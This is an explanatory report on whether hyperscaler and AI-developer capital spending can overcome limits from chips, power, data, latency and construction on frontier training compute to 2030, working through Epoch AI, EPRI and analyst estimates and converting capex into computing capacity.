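# Whether corporate AI investment can overcome chip, power and construction limits on frontier model scaling through 2030

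## What is being scaled, what is being spent and what is disputed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by passing a large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

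Developers have kept raising that figure because larger runs have kept producing better models. Since 2020 the compute in frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better hardware helped, but Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Techniques that developers apply after the initial training now bring a growing share of the gains. Extra compute in the initial training still improves models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026). Five technology companies are betting that this will continue. They are set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Analysts disagree about how much computing capacity such sums can buy by 2030.

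### Three quantities called "compute"

"Compute" can refer to a single training run, a developer's whole fleet of chips or the world's stock of chips. Forecasters go wrong when they apply the growth rate of one to another.

Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed achieved, and the length of the run. An H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of a thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of peak, which deliver roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took several hundred times as much.

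Analysts usually state the computing speed of a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on the chips' specifications, and their performance on real workloads can differ.

The other common measure is electrical capacity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the demand of a million American homes. Sources differ in what they count. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, counts the power that the servers draw and adds 20–30% for cooling and other losses, while Epoch AI puts a whole site at about twice the rated power of its chips. Each chip generation also provides more computing per gigawatt. Dividing OpenAI's disclosed power by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing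 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 two years later.

A developer uses its chips to train models, run experiments and handle inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Inference grows with both the number of users and how heavily they use AI. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the researcher Lennart Heim explained that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily need close to a hundred times the compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

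The table compares the three quantities. Its figures for the world's stock come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Quantity | Recent size | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run | 5×10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) | about 5× a year since 2020 |
| One developer's compute (OpenAI) | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 |
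| World stock of AI chips | about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025, perhaps 12–16 million of them running | about 3× in 2025 |

Another figure, 2.5× a year, describes growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If that rate holds, growth in the total stock of computing power will gradually fall towards it. The fivefold figure for training runs has a different weakness, because developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025.

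Frontier developers can expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. The five best-equipped developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half the world's supply, so they have had room to expand. Epoch AI illustrates the limit: if the two leaders hold 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth has to slow towards the world's rate. Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a longer run makes little economic sense. Part of the fivefold growth has therefore come from longer runs and a larger share of the world's compute, which don't require more chip production but can't keep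 increasing indefinitely.

### From a dollar to a trained model

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, mostly from hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres. So capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, usually comes from a hyperscaler and supports training runs indirectly.

Hyperscalers order chips from designers such as Nvidia or design their own. Almost every order goes to Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures the processors using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

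Finished chips need a completed building with power connected. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Installing the chips takes weeks to months more, and Patel estimates that around 15% of newly deployed Blackwell chips, Nvidia's 2025 generation, need reseating or go back for repair. Companies then divide the computing capacity among different uses. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and its frontier laboratory, DeepMind, shares the rest with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Developers also need compute for inference and experiments, so only part of their share goes to the training run itself, which can last months.

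Many of these steps overlap and the payments come early, so a year's capital expenditure is a poor guide to that year's new compute. Patel says that a large part of Google's 2026 budget goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and on buildings for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reports that some of the industry's spending only maintains existing systems.

None of the inputs can stand in for another. Suppose that a year's supply includes processors for 10 gigawatts of data centres, memory for 9 and powered buildings for 7:

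usable capacity = min(10, 9, 7) = 7 gigawatts

Powered buildings are the binding constraint, meaning the scarce input that sets the limit at a given time, so more of any other input adds little. Without more of them, another billion dollars of processors would go into storage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that he might have chips in inventory "that I can't plug in", a remark collected in Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. A year later, the company cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

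Under the rule, a slow-growing input limits scaling only once its spare capacity is gone. A teaching page from Stanford University misapplies the rule by taking the lowest growth rate among chips, memory, energy and networking and concluding that energy, at 15% a year, sets the pace. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. They could take more processor capacity from phones, but there was almost no spare memory. The limiting input also changes as suppliers respond to shortages, and in the past few years it has shifted from packaging to power and back to chips.

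### Three views of what money can buy

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, scarce training data, and a "latency wall" caused by unavoidable delays in the computation. Capital spending directly affects the first two. The debate now centres on these two, along with construction time and finance, and has produced three views.

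The outbidding view holds that rich buyers can pay their way past every bottleneck. Its strongest case is electricity. An hour of H100 time costs a provider about $1.40, and Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise that to only $1.50. Buyers can therefore afford generators that cost more than twice as much as the most efficient gas turbines, such as aircraft engines, ship engines or fuel cells, when turbines sell out. They can also prepay for supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, customers have reportedly offered to fund SK Hynix's new production lines and even the ASML machines they need. Buyers can also build quickly. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though it started from an idle appliance factory. But outbidding others for existing capacity only reallocates it. A developer that pays $2.40 an hour for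 H100s coming off someone else's contract gains compute without increasing the world's total. Outbidding can serve frontier training until frontier developers hold most of the chips. After that, further growth depends on how much more suppliers produce when prices rise.

On the lead-time view, suppliers cannot increase production much soon enough. Epoch AI estimates the wait at each scale of investment: almost none to rent chips, half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data centre, about two to upgrade a chip factory and four to five to build one from scratch. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. A factory begun at the end of 2026 would start to add significantly to supply at the end of 2030 at the earliest. Patel, who is confident about power, shares this view on chips. A gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion and depends on only about $1.2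 billion of ASML's machines, yet he expects ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines a year to only a little over 100 by 2030, because few people in the world can make the parts. Suppliers are also wary of expanding. Heim points out that TSMC cannot risk a half-empty factory, and The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* finds that hardware makers have invested far too little to keep pace. Even with this slow expansion, Patel calculates that the machines in service in 2030 could support 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if all of them were used for AI, compared with 20 or 30 in 2026.

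On the financing view, engineers can solve the physical problems, but money will run out first. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have absorbed the available chips, fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year, so spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, or nearly twentyfold in three years. Only a dramatic acceleration of the whole economy could pay for that. Signs of strain had appeared by mid-2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital expenditure at five hyperscalers on course to overtake the cash from their operations. Some buyers also limit their spending by choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has complained of rivals who "pull the risk dial too far", as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to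 Investors*. The main counterargument is that revenue is growing fast enough to attract more investment. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and if sales keep growing at anything like that pace, investors will fund far more than today's cash flows suggest. However, one company's exceptional quarter is weak evidence for a forecast to 2030.

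The three views are partly compatible, since much of the disagreement is about which limit arrives first. One limit can also make another worse. Tight supply helped push up the hourly rental price of AI chips by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so when chip production is slow, each dollar buys less computing and companies reach the financial limit sooner.

### Two meanings of "offset"

The claim that investment will offset the bottlenecks can be strong, meaning that compute keeps growing at its past rate, or weak, meaning that it keeps growing but more slowly. Over the four years from 2026 to 2030, growth of 5× a year would multiply compute by 625, while growth of 2.5× a year would multiply it by 39. Both are rapid growth, but the first would produce sixteen times as much compute as the second.

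Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends the strong sense, arguing that existing trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy can all continue to 2030. It lists investor sentiment and the supply of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not. Other work from Epoch AI supports only the weak sense. Its lead-time analysis delays a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Its study of developers' shares expects growth to slow but not stop, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a more pessimistic online essay, projects that training compute will grow a third or a quarter as fast after 2027–2029, so matching the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

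## How much compute scaling to 2030 would need

A good starting target for judging whether investment has overcome the bottlenecks is a 2030 training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, the scale that Epoch AI judged likely to be feasible in its 2024 study. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 in 2019.

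### The trend and the record

Estimates of past compute growth depend on which models and years analysts include. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year for both notable and frontier models. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, gives 4.2 times a year since 2018 for the ten largest models of their time, down from 6.7 before that. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI kept its newer estimate of 5 times a year for language models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Compounded over five years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of nearly eight.

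The record for training compute has risen little since February 2025, when xAI's Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 used about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times as much as GPT-4. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, only a quarter more, and Epoch AI has listed nothing larger since.

### What Epoch AI found in 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could technically keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs then used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to 2×10²⁹. For each of four limits, Epoch projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could devote to a single run, and converted the result into FLOP. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months. To account for uncertainty in the inputs, it repeated the calculation many times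 with randomly drawn values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and derived an 80% range.

| Limit | Projection for one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts across several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | at least 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

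The power estimate, for example, started from US data centre capacity, which was about 40 gigawatts in 2024 and would reach about 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which comes to 8 gigawatts.

The researchers estimated the power needed by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The target run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

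Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with production capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In its central projection, 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. The margin was thin, with a central estimate of 8 gigawatts of available power against the 6 the run would need. At the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data, a run of that size would not be possible. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would pay for the cluster, which it estimated would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

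### The limits that money relieves least

A rich company can order more chips and generators, but it can't order more human writing. The data limit follows from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, after a DeepMind model. It says that a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, meaning each adjustable number in the network. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

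training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP therefore needs about 820 trillion tokens and a model with 41 trillion parameters. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI put the indexed web at 500 trillion tokens, which would support a run of only 8×10²⁸ FLOP. It expected the web to grow by half by 2030, and images and video to add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens. The range in the table is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is worth as training data, and Epoch's estimates ran from 2 to 290.

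Investment can ease the data shortage indirectly by paying for compute to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI roughly calculates that generating good enough data for a model ten times larger than the one producing it takes about as much compute as training the larger model. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 4×10²⁹ FLOP in total, which would worsen the chip and power shortages. Epoch AI considered this approach plausible but unproven at scale, and left synthetic data out of its estimated range.

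A month after the study appeared, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker grades the attempt, and training adjusts the network towards whatever scored well. The model writes its own practice material, so the stock of human text doesn't cap this part of training. Since then the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. EPRI argues that total training compute could therefore keep growing even if pretraining, the initial training on existing data, slowed. The data limit now looks less restrictive than in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers more easily than in other fields.

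Latency sets a minimum time for a training run. A developer feeds data through the network in batches and updates the network after each one, so every batch has to wait for the one before. Within a batch, the data has to pass through the network's layers in order. Adding chips allows larger batches, but above a certain size a larger batch improves the model very little, so still more chips can't shorten the run.

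By the study's own figures, this limit is far away. With batches of 60 million tokens, the 820 trillion tokens make about 14 million batches. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and if depth grows with the cube root of model size, as the researchers assumed, a model of 41 trillion parameters has about 590. At 400 microseconds a layer, each batch takes at least 0.24 seconds and the whole run at least 37 days, well under the 150 days a developer might plan for. The minimum would approach nine months only at 3×10³⁰ FLOP or more.

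The distance between data centres adds little delay. Synchronising them over an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States takes about 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days, far more than 14 million. Google has already trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, according to EPRI. Nvidia has also moved from servers that link eight chips to racks that link 72, and Epoch AI had proposed larger groups of this kind among its remedies. However, reinforcement learning adds a new delay because a checker can't grade an attempt until the model has finished writing it, and attempts at hard problems can be long.

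### Turning the target into chips

Turned round, the formula for training compute gives the number of chips that a run needs:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × duration)

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, and the training run achieves 40% of that speed for 150 days, or 12.96 million seconds. Each chip then contributes about 5.2×10²¹ FLOP, so reaching the target would take 38.6 million H100s.

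Changing the assumptions changes the answer more than threefold:

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Duration | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 150 days | 38.6 million |
| 8-bit | 30% | 150 days | 25.7 million |
| 8-bit | 40% | 150 days | 19.3 million |
| 8-bit | 40% | 6 months | 16 million |
| 8-bit | 40% | 9 months | 10.7 million |

The six-month row uses Epoch AI's assumptions from 2024. Even 19.3 million H100-equivalents is about as many as chip designers had sold in total by the end of 2025, and the training run would use all of them for five months.

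An H100 can calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but less precisely. DeepSeek and Nvidia had both trained models at least partly in 8-bit arithmetic by 2025. EPRI warns that developers may not get the full doubling, because lower precision can hurt the model or reduce chip utilisation. It puts typical utilisation at 30–40%, so the 40% in most of these rows is at the favourable end.

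The nine-month row is close to the longest training run that makes economic sense. If a run goes on too long, a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI puts the limit at about 6 to 14 months. Increases in run length account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

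### What later projections say about power and cost

EPRI's projection starts from demand. It divides the growth in training compute by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows 4-fold a year while training runs become 1.26 times longer and efficiency improves 1.4-fold, power grows about 2.3-fold a year, close to the historical rate. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumes that runs lengthen more slowly, by 10–20% a year, and that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year. On these assumptions, power for the largest run grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts in 2030.

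EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much, and it considers the upper end less achievable. The calculation also treats the three growth rates as independent, but if runs stopped getting longer, developers might accept slower growth in compute rather than build larger clusters to compensate.

The chip calculation gives a similar figure. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, so 19.3 million H100-equivalents would need 21 gigawatts. If efficiency improves by 33% a year until mid-2030, the same computing speed would need about 6 gigawatts.

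A second projection, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), draws on data from about 500 systems. The paper fits trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, about half of it from more chips and half from better ones. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2-fold. The paper extends these trends from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If they continue, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Its building would cost about another $90 billion.

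Such a machine would match 20 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it would perform 1×10²⁹ FLOP in 150 days, half the target, and 1.9×10²⁹ in nine months. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled its speed, the machine would reach the target in 150 days. Continued growth in single machines at the past rate would therefore be just about enough, provided that the owner gives the whole machine to one run. Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money were attainable and expected power to be the main obstacle, because no industrial site has ever drawn 9 gigawatts. They expected developers to respond by spreading runs over several sites.

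Pilz and colleagues' data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and growth has since been faster than their trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues projected a machine equal to 500,000 H100s for June 2026. By late May Meta's Prometheus site already had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and in November Epoch AI put the Colossus 2 site in Memphis at 1.5 million. The comparison is rough because the projection is based on 16-bit speed and the newer figures aren't.

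Announced plans don't yet reach the target. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI expects by January 2028, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and the 150-day run in 8-bit arithmetic would need five sites of that size. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. Five months at that rate would total about 2.3×10²⁸ FLOP, a ninth of the target.

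### The growth rate the target implies

The last step is to compare the target with the record. It is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, and from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is five years:

(2×10²⁹ ÷ 5×10²⁶)^(1/5) = 400^(1/5) ≈ 3.3

To reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year from Grok 4, or 3-fold if the deadline is the end of 2030. Both rates are below the historical trend. If compute grew 5-fold a year, the largest run would reach 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030, eight times the target. A developer could therefore reach the target even if scaling slowed considerably, so such a run would not prove that the historical trend had continued. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for the computing power of newly sold chips, the largest run would reach 5×10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2030, a quarter of the target.

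Longer training runs can provide part of the needed increase in compute. If a developer that now trains for 120 days extends its runs to nine months, the same cluster delivers 2.25 times as much compute per run. The cluster's effective speed then has to grow only 2.8-fold a year.

### How the target goes wrong

The calculation depends on a starting point that outsiders can't observe well. Many of the estimates for recent models are guesses from indirect evidence. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and reasons partly from the likely size of earlier Claude models. Developers also start runs many months before they release the results. The table shows how much the starting point matters when the deadline is the end of 2030:

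| Largest run by the end of 2026 | Growth then needed each year |
|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (nothing larger than Grok 4) | 4.5× |
| 2×10²⁷ FLOP (a moderately larger secret run) | 3.2× |
| 5.6×10²⁷ FLOP (fivefold growth continued after Grok 4) | 2.4× |

Data centres give some idea of which row is right. Colossus 2, running in 8-bit arithmetic for 150 days, could perform about 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP, thirty times as much as Grok 4 used. But developers rarely devote a whole site to one run for that long. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that ratio still holds, the largest run started today would use around 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP, which supports the middle row. It would also mean that a machine just large enough to reach the 2030 target in five months may never spend that long on a single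 run.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to define a run. Pretraining occupies one cluster for a continuous period, which suits the formula. Reinforcement learning can take place later, on different chips, and much of it consists of generating text. Chips generating text often wait for data from memory, so utilisation tends to be lower. Suppose half of the 2×10²⁹ FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 20% utilisation and the other half to pretraining at 40%. The 150-day run in 8-bit arithmetic would then need 29 million H100-equivalents instead of 19.3 million. A forecaster should calculate each stage separately, add them, and check that the historical figures include both stages before comparing them with the total.

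The target also measures training compute, which is only loosely related to how good the model is. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If that continued from mid-2025 to mid-2030, a developer would then need less than 10²⁷ FLOP to match a 2×10²⁹ FLOP run that used 2025 methods. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

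FLOP counts can also mislead about hardware, because chips differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning involves much the same kind of work as running agents, so a fleet's usefulness for training may grow faster than its capacity in H100-equivalents.

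## How to convert capital spending into computing capacity

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. To estimate computing capacity from such a figure, a forecaster needs to know how much of the money is spent on AI and how much computing each dollar buys. The amount of computing per dollar depends partly on how much the buyers' own demand raises prices.

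### What the companies are spending

Fitzgerald collects the companies' figures after each quarter's results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same 2026 guidance from Amazon and Microsoft, and Microsoft's spending for the quarter.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
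| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | +84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

To meet their guidance, Google and Meta will need to spend much more in the fourth quarter, with Google spending $63–73 billion and Meta $49–59 billion. Late deliveries have already cut Microsoft's total and could push some of Google's and Meta's spending into 2027.

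For 2027, Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending and Google said its spending would "increase significantly", but neither gave a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Google has signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion, more than four times its 2026 budget, to secure equipment, energy and other supplies over several years.

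Forecasters have repeatedly set their estimates too low. In December 2025, they expected five hyperscalers (the four plus Oracle) to spend a little over $600 billion in 2026, up 36% (IEEE ComSoc, *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026*, 2025). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now shows an 87% rise, from $416 billion to $777 billion. Wall Street's consensus for AI spending alone rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the long-run trend at 70% a year, which would have brought the five companies to $770 billion in 2026, so spending is running at or above trend.

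### Why the totals differ

Published totals for 2026 run from about $690 billion to $957 billion, mainly because they cover different companies and periods. The lowest, from FactSet (2026), covers the five hyperscalers over their 2026 fiscal years. Microsoft's ended in June and Oracle's in May, so the total leaves out the months when spending was highest. The highest, from the research firm TrendForce, adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce forecasts that the nine companies' spending will rise 106% in 2026 and another 60% in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, counts the 14 largest listed data centre operators but reaches only about $750 billion, probably because the estimate predates some of the year's budget increases.

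Spending figures also differ in how they treat finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald adds finance leases to its quarterly total. Meta's guidance includes principal payments on these leases, according to its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Epoch AI used the companies' regulatory filings to calculate cash spending plus new finance leases for each, and arrived at a total of nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025. Vanguard's figure for the same year is about a sixth lower.

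Some data centre construction never appears in the capex of the company that uses it. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Texas and Louisiana, together expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Partners are providing the other $33 billion. Adding AI developers' compute spending to cloud companies' capex can also count the same hardware twice. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony, but most of that is rent for machines that already appear in a cloud company's capex.

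A forecaster calculating a growth rate should take both years from the same series. Comparing TrendForce's 2026 total with Vanguard's 2025 total gives growth of 130%, higher than either source reports.

### What a dollar buys

About three-quarters of the five hyperscalers' 2026 spending is for AI, and the rest is for traditional cloud services, according to the December forecast that IEEE ComSoc cites. At Amazon, the cloud business accounted for only 65% of third-quarter capex because the company also has to equip its retail operations. The AI share has probably risen since the forecast, which left about $150 billion for everything else. If that amount hasn't changed, AI now accounts for 81% of total capex, which Vanguard puts at $777 billion.

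About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Google expects the servers to last six years and the data centres 7 to 40, so a company can refit a building with new chips several times. AI chips alone account for a smaller share of capital spending than servers and networking equipment as a whole. Quarterly estimates from Epoch AI add up to $196 billion of AI chip purchases worldwide in 2025. The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If they also made 71% of the chip purchases, chips accounted for about a third of their capital spending that year.

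Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. This 68 to 32 split is close to Google's. Other estimates vary by a factor of two. S&P Global (2026) gives $25–30 billion for a data centre built for inference. The brokerage Bernstein puts the cost at about $35 billion and Nvidia at $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suggests that Nvidia was looking ahead to future chip generations. Estimates are also lower when the gigawatt includes power for cooling as well as servers.

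Cost per H100-equivalent is more useful for a forecast, because each chip generation fits more computing into a gigawatt. Bernstein's estimate implies about $5.9 million for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, including $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. The rack holds 72 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

$5.9 million ÷ (72 × 2.5) ≈ $33,000 per H100-equivalent

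Figures for 2025 can be used to check this method. Three-quarters of Vanguard's figure of $416 billion is $312 billion, which would buy 9.5 million H100-equivalents at $33,000 each. Chip designers sold about 13 million that year, and 71% of that is 9.2 million. The inputs are too imprecise to expect such a close match, since the 75% share is a forecast for a different year and some of the money paid for buildings that opened later. Still, the result suggests that the method gives the right order of magnitude.

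The cost per H100-equivalent at an individual site can differ widely from the average. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion, or about $50,000 each. Amazon filled the site with its own Trainium2 chips, which are cheap but slower than Nvidia's, so the same computing speed takes more power and building space.

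### From spending growth to capacity growth

For a forecast of growth, the conversion is a multiplication:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI has estimated that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, improves by about 30% a year. With spending growing 70% a year, each year's purchases would provide about 2.2 times as much new capacity as the previous year's (1.7 × 1.3).

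In October 2026 Epoch AI put the measured rate a little higher, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also reports that the total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

A newer estimate of price-performance closes the gap. Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. That ratio rose 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or 45% a year in ordinary dollars. Company budgets are in ordinary dollars, so the 45% figure applies, and 1.7 × 1.45 gives about 2.5.

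The average hides how unevenly the gains arrived. Adding up the quarterly figures gives the following:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× |

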